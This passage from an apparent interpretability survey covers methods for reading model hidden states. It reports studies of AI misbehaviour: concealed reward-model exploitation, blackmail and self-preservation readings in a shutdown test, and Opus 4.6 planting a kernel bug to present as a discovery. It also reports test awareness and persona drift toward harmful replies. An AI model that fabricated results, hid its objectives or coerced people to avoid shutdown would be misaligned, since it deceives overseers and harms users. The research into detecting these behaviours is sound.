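2. For each new hidden state, *V* writes several descriptions, and *R* turns each one back into a vector.
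3. Each description earns a reward equal to minus its squared error. Reinforcement learning makes *V* more likely to write the kind that earned more. (Ordinary gradient training cannot reach *V* through *R*, because words are discrete.)
4. *R* takes an ordinary training step towards the original hidden states.

The reward does not measure whether the text is readable English. In early experiments without the first step, some runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far during reinforcement learning together prevented this.

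The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the average hidden state scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Among the open models, the NLA for Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71, and the released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, has a reported score of 0.752 on its training data.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because summarizing the text is enough to reach around half of the final score. The score is already 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step, which used summaries from a model that had read the text but never saw a hidden state. The descriptions did become more informative during reinforcement learning on all the tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in Opus 4.6's accuracy on one classification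 test.

### A wrong tool result, and a hidden objective

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

The NLA's descriptions at successive tokens suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. The descriptions did not mention deception until the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy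 as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't test this conclusion, which rests on the descriptions alone.

The auditing benchmark tests whether NLAs help with a complete investigation. Its target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The target's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

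Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to any of the target's training data. Agents with SAEs found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did not benefit, because they tended to search for "reward model" and find the Oxford documents almost at once. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

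The researchers built this NLA from the target itself, so the verbaliser had also learned about the Oxford study. Given a hidden state about chocolate in a recipe, it might have drawn the study from its own weights. The clue would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the target represented at that token. Giving the same verbaliser hidden states from an ordinary model would show how often it mentions the study unprompted.

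### The Jacobian lens

A method from July 2026 avoids this problem because it uses no second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, keep the logit lens's idea of scoring every token in the vocabulary, but first measure how the states at each layer affect the model's output. For layer *l*, they compute

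*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian, of how much each number in the final hidden state at position *t*′ changes when a number in the layer-*l* state at position *t* changes slightly. The average runs over all positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and 1,000 short texts. A reading of the hidden state *h*ₗ is then

softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

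where *W* is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling the model applies before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Because the average includes later positions, the list contains words that the state makes the model more likely to use at some point, as well as candidates for the next token. Averaging over many texts removes effects peculiar to one of them. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*ₗ changes nothing.

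When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens ranked "color" first in the early middle layers, then "Mars" and then "red" in later ones. The logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the way through the network, before finding "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer that predicts the final output, gave "red" from 38% of the way through, without showing the intermediate step that a researcher would want to see. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a similar contrast in an open model that was describing a ball game without naming it. The Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation at about 0.001.

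The lens can also show several steps of a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers.

**Does the model use these words?** To find out, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the hidden state. Each word has its own direction at each layer. If *V* holds the directions for two words and *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then *c* = *V*⁺*h* gives the amount of each word in the state, and the edited state is

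*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

where σ swaps the two amounts. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

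Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which is good evidence that the model first represents the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The lens can also show words that the model isn't using. While Sonnet 4.5 worked on questions about a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked highly whatever the question was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed "García Márquez" to "Hugo" when it had to name an author in that language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. Conversely, the lens can miss information that the model needs. The model broke lines at about the right length while the lens showed no numbers, although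 numbers appeared once someone asked how long the line was.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the words in the lens with the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. Invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss this comparison, and one also replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the lens, a technique, from the "J-space", the set of states that can be built from a few of the lens's word directions. Only the lens is needed to follow a model's states through a run.

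### Readings along a run

A researcher follows a run by repeating the reading at successive tokens, either at one layer or pooled over the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Sonnet 4.5 in a test where an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and planning to shut the assistant down. The table lists readings from the prompt, before the model had written anything.

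| Point in the prompt | Words ranked highly by the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|
| Early in the prompt | fake, fictional |
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black (as in "blackmail"), compromise, scandal |
| End of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| Announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| Timestamp showing that it is near | destruction, death, shutdown |
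| Last position before the model's turn | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the sequence as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion. The last row is not a plan, though, and Sonnet 4.5 never tried blackmail in 180 runs of this test. The words may partly reflect an understanding of the story, since any competent reader of these emails would think of leverage and scandal. The researchers also chose which positions to show.

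An intervention provides further evidence for the first row. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the middle layers. The model then said that the situation was a test in 3% of attempts, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 attempts. Its recognition of the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused in most cases. Removing the directions for "leverage" or "survival" would help show whether the states in the later rows also affect behaviour.

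In a second example, Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in an operating system kernel during a coding session, found none, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" then stayed in the readings while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. The timing of these words is as useful as their meaning to a researcher looking for the moment a run went wrong.

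Researchers can also use NLA descriptions to plot a curve over time. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over five such transcripts and counted how often its descriptions mentioned each language. Mentions of the language the model eventually used appeared well before it switched, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the data. This is one of the most convincing results for NLAs because the readings led to a prediction that people could check without the model.

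A gap in the readings is hard to interpret. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any one time, across all the middle layers combined. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readings within a few words, but the model can still retrieve them through attention. So if a goal disappears from the readings at step 20 of a run, the agent may just not be using it at that moment.

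Sampling tokens can also miss relevant information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test by reading descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. In the blackmail test, such signs appeared less often in these descriptions than in the model's written reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the test in only a small part of a long response, and even descriptions of tokens right beside the mention didn't reflect it.

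Describing only what has changed might be more efficient. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's hidden states from those of a copy trained to conceal a secret word. Describing the difference revealed the word for most of the copies they tested. Subtracting successive hidden states within one run would be a natural next experiment.

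### When a description invents details

The main objection to verbal readings is that a language model writes them, and language models produce false claims. Given a passage on Korean history, the NLA for Opus 4.6 generated the claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations.

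Experiments with secret words are evidence against a stronger version of the objection, that the verbaliser just guesses the text around the token and comments on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve models, three versions of each of four base models, which their developers had trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Verbalisers trained on the base models named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. They could not have identified it from the text alone, because the three versions of each base model received identical prompts.

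*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that Qwen3-8B usually judged hidden attributes, such as the native language of someone writing in English, more accurately from NLA descriptions of a text than from the text itself. The verbaliser receives only the hidden state, so the evidence must have been in that state. But the verbaliser could have drawn the conclusion itself. For example, the state might encode odd word order and missing articles, and the verbaliser might infer from these that the writer is Russian, even though the original model never did.

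An invented claim should contribute little to rebuilding the hidden state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two models were not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

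*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a deeper weakness in the training score, which compares each reconstruction with a single hidden state and never with a set of alternatives. A description therefore need not rule out other accounts of the same state. A high score also doesn't mean that a description covers what matters for behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of intermediate concepts such as "China" without using the lens, then split each one in two. The part made from the lens's word directions held 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of questions. Swapping the rest changed it on 28%. A description could account for 80% of the variance in a hidden state and still leave out the part that determined the answer.

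The verbaliser's true claims recur at neighbouring tokens more often than its false ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs. This is a sensible filter, but the readings are not independent. Neighbouring hidden states are similar and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it could repeat the same mistake.

**Edits.** To test a description's effect on behaviour, a researcher can change it, run the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference to the model's hidden state:

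Δ = *R*(*z*_edited) − *R*(*z*_original)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the hidden state at the end of a couplet's first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and replacing related words such as "carrots". In about half of the attempts, Opus 4.6 then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not mention any number the model could give. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than steering with a random vector. However, Opus's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through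 Anthropic's public interface.

As a simpler check, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) replaces the hidden state while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed, then tests whether their ranking changes. If it doesn't, the reading depends on the list, not the state.

**Agreement with the Jacobian lens.** Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same hidden objective as the one in the auditing benchmark. "Reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's readings at the start of answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?", and never did in a normal model. This supports the NLA's finding, and the lens has no verbaliser that could have supplied the idea from memory. The two methods also broadly agree on where Opus 4.6 recognises a test. A simple score based on the lens's readings for "fictional" and "simulation" separated positions that the NLA had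 flagged from others with an AUC of 0.853.

The two methods give different results for the Russian reply. The NLA described the user as Russian from early in the message, but the Jacobian lens, applied to the same layer, found nothing specific to Russian before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so it had other cues. The lens may have missed a concept that the model spreads over many tokens, or the hidden states may have held only the cues, from which the verbaliser inferred that the user was Russian. Switching off any early signal and checking whether the model still replies in Russian would help decide between these explanations.

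Measurements of invented detail so far cover only claims about the input, which people can check against the text. The evidence for a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is indirect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of suspicion equally often or less often in all eleven. This makes comparisons between conditions fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether a single sentence about a single token is true.

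### Cost and types of error

| Method | Preparation | One reading | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | One matrix multiplication | Fragments in early layers |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients over 10 to 1,000 short texts | Two matrix multiplications | Misses ideas that have no one-token name, and how ideas relate |
| LatentQA reader | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | A short generated answer | Builds an answer around the question |
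| NLA | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on two models | About 500 generated tokens | False names, quotations and other specifics |

As a rough estimate, a model with 60 layers, 5,000 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 18 billion weights and performs about as many multiplications per token. An NLA reading of 500 tokens therefore takes about 9 trillion multiplications. A Jacobian lens reading at one layer takes 25 million for *J*ₗ and 750 million for the unembedding, so the NLA reading takes more than 10,000 times as many. The NLA also takes more computation to prepare. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, whereas the Jacobian lens already beat the logit and tuned lenses when Gurnee and colleagues computed it from ten texts.

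The lens needs fewer resources but gives less information. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected, and it shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with an "oracle lens", for which they trained two more models to produce short phrases. At the timestamp in the blackmail test, it returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", which makes clear who is under threat. Its phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5, after rescaling.

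Gurnee and colleagues also gave an automated investigator either NLA descriptions or Jacobian lens readings and asked it to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It did about equally well with either on four of them. On the transcript with the rewarded even numbers, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10.0 with the NLA, because the lens readings "reward" and "rejection" were too vague to show whether the model suspected a test. On the Russian reply, it scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA. The correct answers came from the original NLA study, so the NLA had an advantage, and the benchmark cannot detect mistakes that the NLA makes consistently.

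Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The median coding run in Silva and colleagues' study had 36,000 tokens and 52 steps. Describing every token would produce about 18 million tokens of text, compared with 26,000 for one description per step. A researcher could run the Jacobian lens over every token, find where the leading words change, and use the NLA on those tokens and a few nearby.

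## Measuring how the hidden state moves

Researchers can use a probe score or a written description to describe what one hidden state contains. They can also ignore the content and measure the path from one state to the next, as Elman did with his recurrent network in 1991. Measures of speed or direction need no labels, so researchers can compute them for any run of an open model, but interpreting a difference between two paths is much harder.

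### Change between tokens and between layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, define two kinds of change. If *h*(*t*, *l*) is the hidden state at token *t* after layer *l*, and layer 0 is the token's vector before the first layer, then

Δtime(*t*, *l*) = ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t* − 1, *l*)‖

Δlayer(*t*, *l*) = ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t*, *l* − 1)‖

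The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Here is an invented model with two layers and two numbers in each hidden state:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Token 2 | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Token 3 | (4, 3) | (4, 5) | (4, 6) |

At token 2 and layer 1, the change between tokens is the distance from (1, 0) to (4, 4), which is 5. The change between layers is the distance from (4, 1) to (4, 4), which is 3. For the same token at layer 2, the change between tokens is 3 and the change between layers is 2. For token 3, the change between tokens is 1 at layer 1 and 4 at layer 2, and the change between layers is 2 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2.

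The change between layers measures how much a layer added to the residual stream. The change between tokens compares two separately computed states, so it partly reflects the difference between one word and the next.

Furuya and Tanimura combine the two into a score called StALT. At each token, a softmax turns the changes between layers into weights that add up to 1, and the score is the weighted average of the changes between tokens:

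*W*(*t*, *l*) = exp(Δlayer(*t*, *l*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(Δlayer(*t*, *k*)/τ)

StALT = average over *t* of Σₗ *W*(*t*, *l*) × Δtime(*t*, *l*)

With τ = 1, the weights in the example are 0.73 and 0.27 at both tokens. Token 2 contributes 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 3 = 4.46, token 3 contributes 1.81, and the score is 3.13. In real models, one layer usually gets nearly all the weight. Setting τ close to zero, which selects the layer with the largest change, changed the AUC by at most 0.0003 in ten tests. StALT is therefore roughly the speed of the hidden state at whichever layer changes it most.

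### Speed in correct and incorrect runs

Furuya and Tanimura first compared a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. In Qwen, the hidden state moved more in correct runs than in incorrect ones, especially near the end. This gap extended across many of the upper layers when they measured movement from token to token, but was concentrated in a few when they measured it from layer to layer. The gap was larger for mathematics and physics than for history and law. Llama showed little difference anywhere. The models also differ in size and maker, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

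A larger evaluation covered five reasoning models and two others. The table shows how well StALT separated correct from incorrect runs, compared with predicting that shorter runs are correct.

| Model | MATH-500, length | MATH-500, StALT | MMLU-Pro science, length | MMLU-Pro science, StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
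| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Across all seven models and five sets of questions, StALT had a higher AUC than length in 10 of the 35 cases, tied in 5 and had a lower AUC in 20. Nine of the ten wins came from the Qwen3 family, where the researchers had first noticed the pattern. For the two reasoning models from other makers, counting tokens worked better on every set. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 runs of similar length, so it measures something besides length in that model. But the comparison pools different problems, and some of that predictive power may come from how hard they were.

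Furuya and Tanimura also conclude that how far the state moves predicts correctness and its direction does not, because cosine similarity between successive states did worse than chance. But an AUC far below 0.5 is still informative, because one can reverse the prediction. For Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, this turns an AUC of 0.16 into 0.84, above StALT's 0.81, so direction seems to carry much the same information as distance.

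The researchers then varied how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do for itself. On mathematics problems with integer answers, StALT was higher in the fully trained model with thinking switched off than in the base model, and higher still with thinking switched on. It fell among both correct and incorrect runs when the prompt supplied a worked solution. It also fell when the researchers trained the model on the solutions, even though accuracy improved slightly. These results fit the idea that StALT reflects internal reasoning. But on graduate-level science questions, the score was highest with thinking switched off, although thinking made the answers much more accurate. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that tokens spent recalling facts dilute the average. That may be true, but a higher score still doesn't reliably indicate more reasoning. All of these changes also altered the text the model wrote.

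### Why longer paths look less direct

Another measure is directness, the distance from the start of a path to its end divided by the distance travelled. In the example, the hidden state at layer 2 moves from (1, 2) to (4, 2) to (4, 6). It travels 3 + 4 = 7 and ends 5 away from where it started, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Directness falls as a path gets longer, even when nothing else about the path changes. After *n* equal steps in random directions, a walker is typically about √*n* steps from the start, so directness is about 1/√*n*. That is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Models write more on hard problems, so their paths on those problems will look less direct because of length alone.

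*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared six reasoning models with matched models without reasoning training on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. The researchers traced the hidden state's path at a fixed layer, sampling every tenth token. Before any correction, harder problems had less direct paths. To correct for length, they predicted each path's directness from the logarithm of its length and subtracted the prediction from the measured value. The relationship then reversed in all three subjects, and harder problems tended to have more direct paths than their length would predict.

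In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. The corresponding figures were +0.05 and −0.11 in mathematics, and +0.26 and +0.24 in logic. The programming result is good evidence that reasoning training changes something besides length, but the logic result shows that the same pattern can appear without that training. It is unclear from either result what the models were doing differently, although the pattern was stronger where the written reasoning contained more changes of strategy and more checks on uncertainty.

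A second measure, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state's successive steps from one token to the next, has a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) calculated it in the last layer of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It averaged about −0.4 in law, science, programming and mathematics, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and the MLPs drive reasoning in opposing directions.

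Points scattered at random would also give a cosine between successive steps close to −0.4. Suppose each state is drawn independently around a fixed centre, with variance σ². Each step ends where the next begins, so the expected product of two successive steps is −σ². The expected squared length of each step is 2σ², so the cosine is about −σ²/2σ² = −0.5. A value of −0.4 can therefore arise without oscillation, as long as the states of successive tokens are not very similar.

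Using a fixed number of tokens removes the most obvious effect of length, but not the effect of question difficulty. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), a classifier used the shape of the path over the first 64 tokens to predict whether answers were correct. On questions it had not been trained on, it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88 in three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But the study had only 86 questions with three attempts at each, and for most questions the attempts were all right or all wrong, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising hard questions.

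### Classifying answers by displacement between layers

Speed and directness reduce each step to a number, which throws away most of the information about where the state went. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, first tried such measures between layers, including speed, acceleration and curvature. None of them consistently identified correct answers across benchmarks and models. The researchers then gave a classifier the full displacement vectors:

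*d*(*t*, *l*) = *h*(*t*, *l* + 1) − *h*(*t*, *l*)

The path goes through all the layers at the first token, then all the layers at the second, and so on. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, takes in the vectors in this order and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The benchmark supplied the candidate answers, so the experiment examines how a model processes an answer it is given. Damirchi and colleagues leave model-generated reasoning for future work.

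Each classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on one benchmark and tested on eight others, covering science, reading comprehension and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy on those eight benchmarks.

| Trained on | Linear probe, middle layer | LSTM on hidden states | LSTM on displacements | Displacements, order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
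| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% | 72.7% |

For comparison, Llama itself averaged 75.7% over all nine benchmarks when the prompt included examples. The LSTM's results are good, and the last column suggests that the order of the updates matters. But the LSTM has 4.76 million parameters and uses every layer, while the probe is linear and uses only one, so part of the LSTM's advantage over the probe may have nothing to do with how the hidden state moves.

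Damirchi and colleagues argue that displacements remove fixed content, such as which word a token is, and leave the process of refining it. The table supports this only for OpenBookQA. After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM did better with hidden states than with displacements. Displacements also remove less than they appear to, because a token's displacements add up to its final hidden state minus its starting vector, and an LSTM can learn to compute this sum.

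The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. This gap needs explaining before anyone relies on the method, because the first classifier may be using an accidental feature of how the researchers formatted or scored the answers.

### Regimes borrowed from brain recordings

Neuroscientists can distinguish waking from deep sleep or anaesthesia by the rhythm of brain activity without knowing what the person is thinking about. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, applied similar measures to GPT-2-medium. They recorded 128 numbers from four of the model's 24 layers as it wrote 256 tokens, so the path they measured runs from one token to the next.

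Their index averages two quantities after putting them on a common scale. One depends on the Hurst exponent *H*, which measures how long fluctuations persist. Unrelated fluctuations give 0.5, and the index gives the most credit to 0.7, a value typical of the waking brain. The other measures how much synchrony varies. After filtering out all but slow waves, Ugail and Howard assign each recorded number *i* a phase θᵢ, its position in the wave, and calculate

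*R*(*t*) = | average over *i* of exp(iθᵢ(*t*)) |

*R* is 1 when all the waves are in step and near 0 when they are spread evenly. The second quantity is the standard deviation of *R* over time.

The index averaged 0.41 on reasoning prompts, which asked for proofs, plans or explanations. It averaged −0.58 on prompts that asked for a repeated word, and −0.19 when the model answered reasoning prompts with very random sampling. Removing attention heads from the last four layers gave an average of 0.17, and adding noise to their weights gave 0.19. Each condition had 15 runs. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between reasoning prompts and random sampling was statistically significant. The published means and standard errors imply a *t* statistic of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, but the paper reports 2.48, so at least one of the published figures must be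 wrong.

The damaged models are the most revealing part of the study because the recorded layers were all in the first half of the network, before the damage. Given the same text, those layers would have produced the same hidden states as in the intact model, so any real difference must have come from the text that the damaged model went on to write. The same is true of random sampling, which changes how the software picks tokens but doesn't change the network. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that variety and repetition in the text could affect the index, and they recommend controls for this. Without those controls, the index may only be a complicated way to detect repetitive or incoherent writing, which one could measure from the text itself.

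### Drift along the assistant axis

A path is easier to interpret if the researcher chooses a meaningful direction in advance and measures movement along it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for the helpful AI assistant character that chat models play by default. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To find the direction, they instructed each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. Another model judged which answers fully adopted the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in those answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and then subtracted:

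*v* = average state as the assistant − average of the role states

The position of a hidden state *h* on this axis is its projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, with *v* scaled to length 1. A higher value means the state is closer to the assistant. The axis closely matched the direction along which the roles varied most, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to claim a human name or past, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

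Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and averaged the model's position along the axis over each reply. The model stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. It moved steadily away in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Typical causes were emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

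The model's position seems to depend mostly on the latest user message, rather than on a drift that grows with each turn. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The model can also move back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations returned it to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. Researchers could test whether anything besides the text builds up over a conversation by sending the same final message after short and long histories and comparing the positions.

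Harmful answers are more common when the position is low. When Lu and colleagues asked a harmful question after a turn of role-play, the position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but those far from it did so only in some roles. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. The curve can therefore show that the model has left its usual role, but not which role it has taken on.

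**Holding the model in place.** To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

In the two-dimensional example, let *v* be (1, 0) and τ be 3. The state (1, 2) has a position of 1 along *v*, which is below the minimum, so capping moves it to (3, 2). The state (4, 2) is already above the minimum, so capping doesn't change it. Capping therefore leaves most ordinary replies unchanged, whereas steering changes every state.

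The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. According to the paper, they reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to obtain them, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. The researchers chose the settings using these same evaluations, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. They also replayed conversations that had ended badly, with the same user messages. In one, Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, its reply treated them as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These results are much stronger evidence than the correlation alone that position on the axis contributes to harmful answers.

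But the position of a normal reply depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine between another language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.97. On the English axis, the model's default state in all 30 other languages was below the English minimum. The curve could therefore drop when a user changes language even if the model stays in its role, and a cap calibrated in English would alter ordinary replies in other languages.

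The stability seen in coding conversations may not extend to long agent runs either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations with the history of long coding sessions, including one of 9,643 steps, and found that many no longer behaved like the usual assistant. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the history did not reliably reverse the change. These tests measured the models' answers, so we don't yet know whether their hidden states move along the assistant axis at the same time.

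## Finding the steps that decided the outcome

A drop along the assistant axis shows when a model changed, but the run might have ended the same way without the change. To learn whether a moment affected the outcome, a researcher has to restart the run at that point, let it continue differently, and compare the endings.

Finding what decided the outcome is harder for a chain of thought than for a single output. In their conference slides for *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) list five reasons. The computation is long and serial, since every token depends on all those before it. It is random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and answers. Tokens are discrete, so researchers cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can an activation. There is no gradient through the random choice of a token, so multiplying activation by gradient cannot measure how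 much a word written a thousand tokens earlier contributed to the final answer. Finally, there is no obvious unit of analysis, because a token is usually too small to mean much and a paragraph may mix several steps.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, uses the sentence as its unit and repeated sampling in place of the missing gradient.

### Resampling with and without a sentence

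To measure the importance of a sentence *S* in a finished chain of thought, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep the text up to the point just before *S* and let the model continue 100 times. Each time, it writes some sentence *T* where *S* used to be.
2. Keep the text up to and including *S*, and let the model continue another 100 times.
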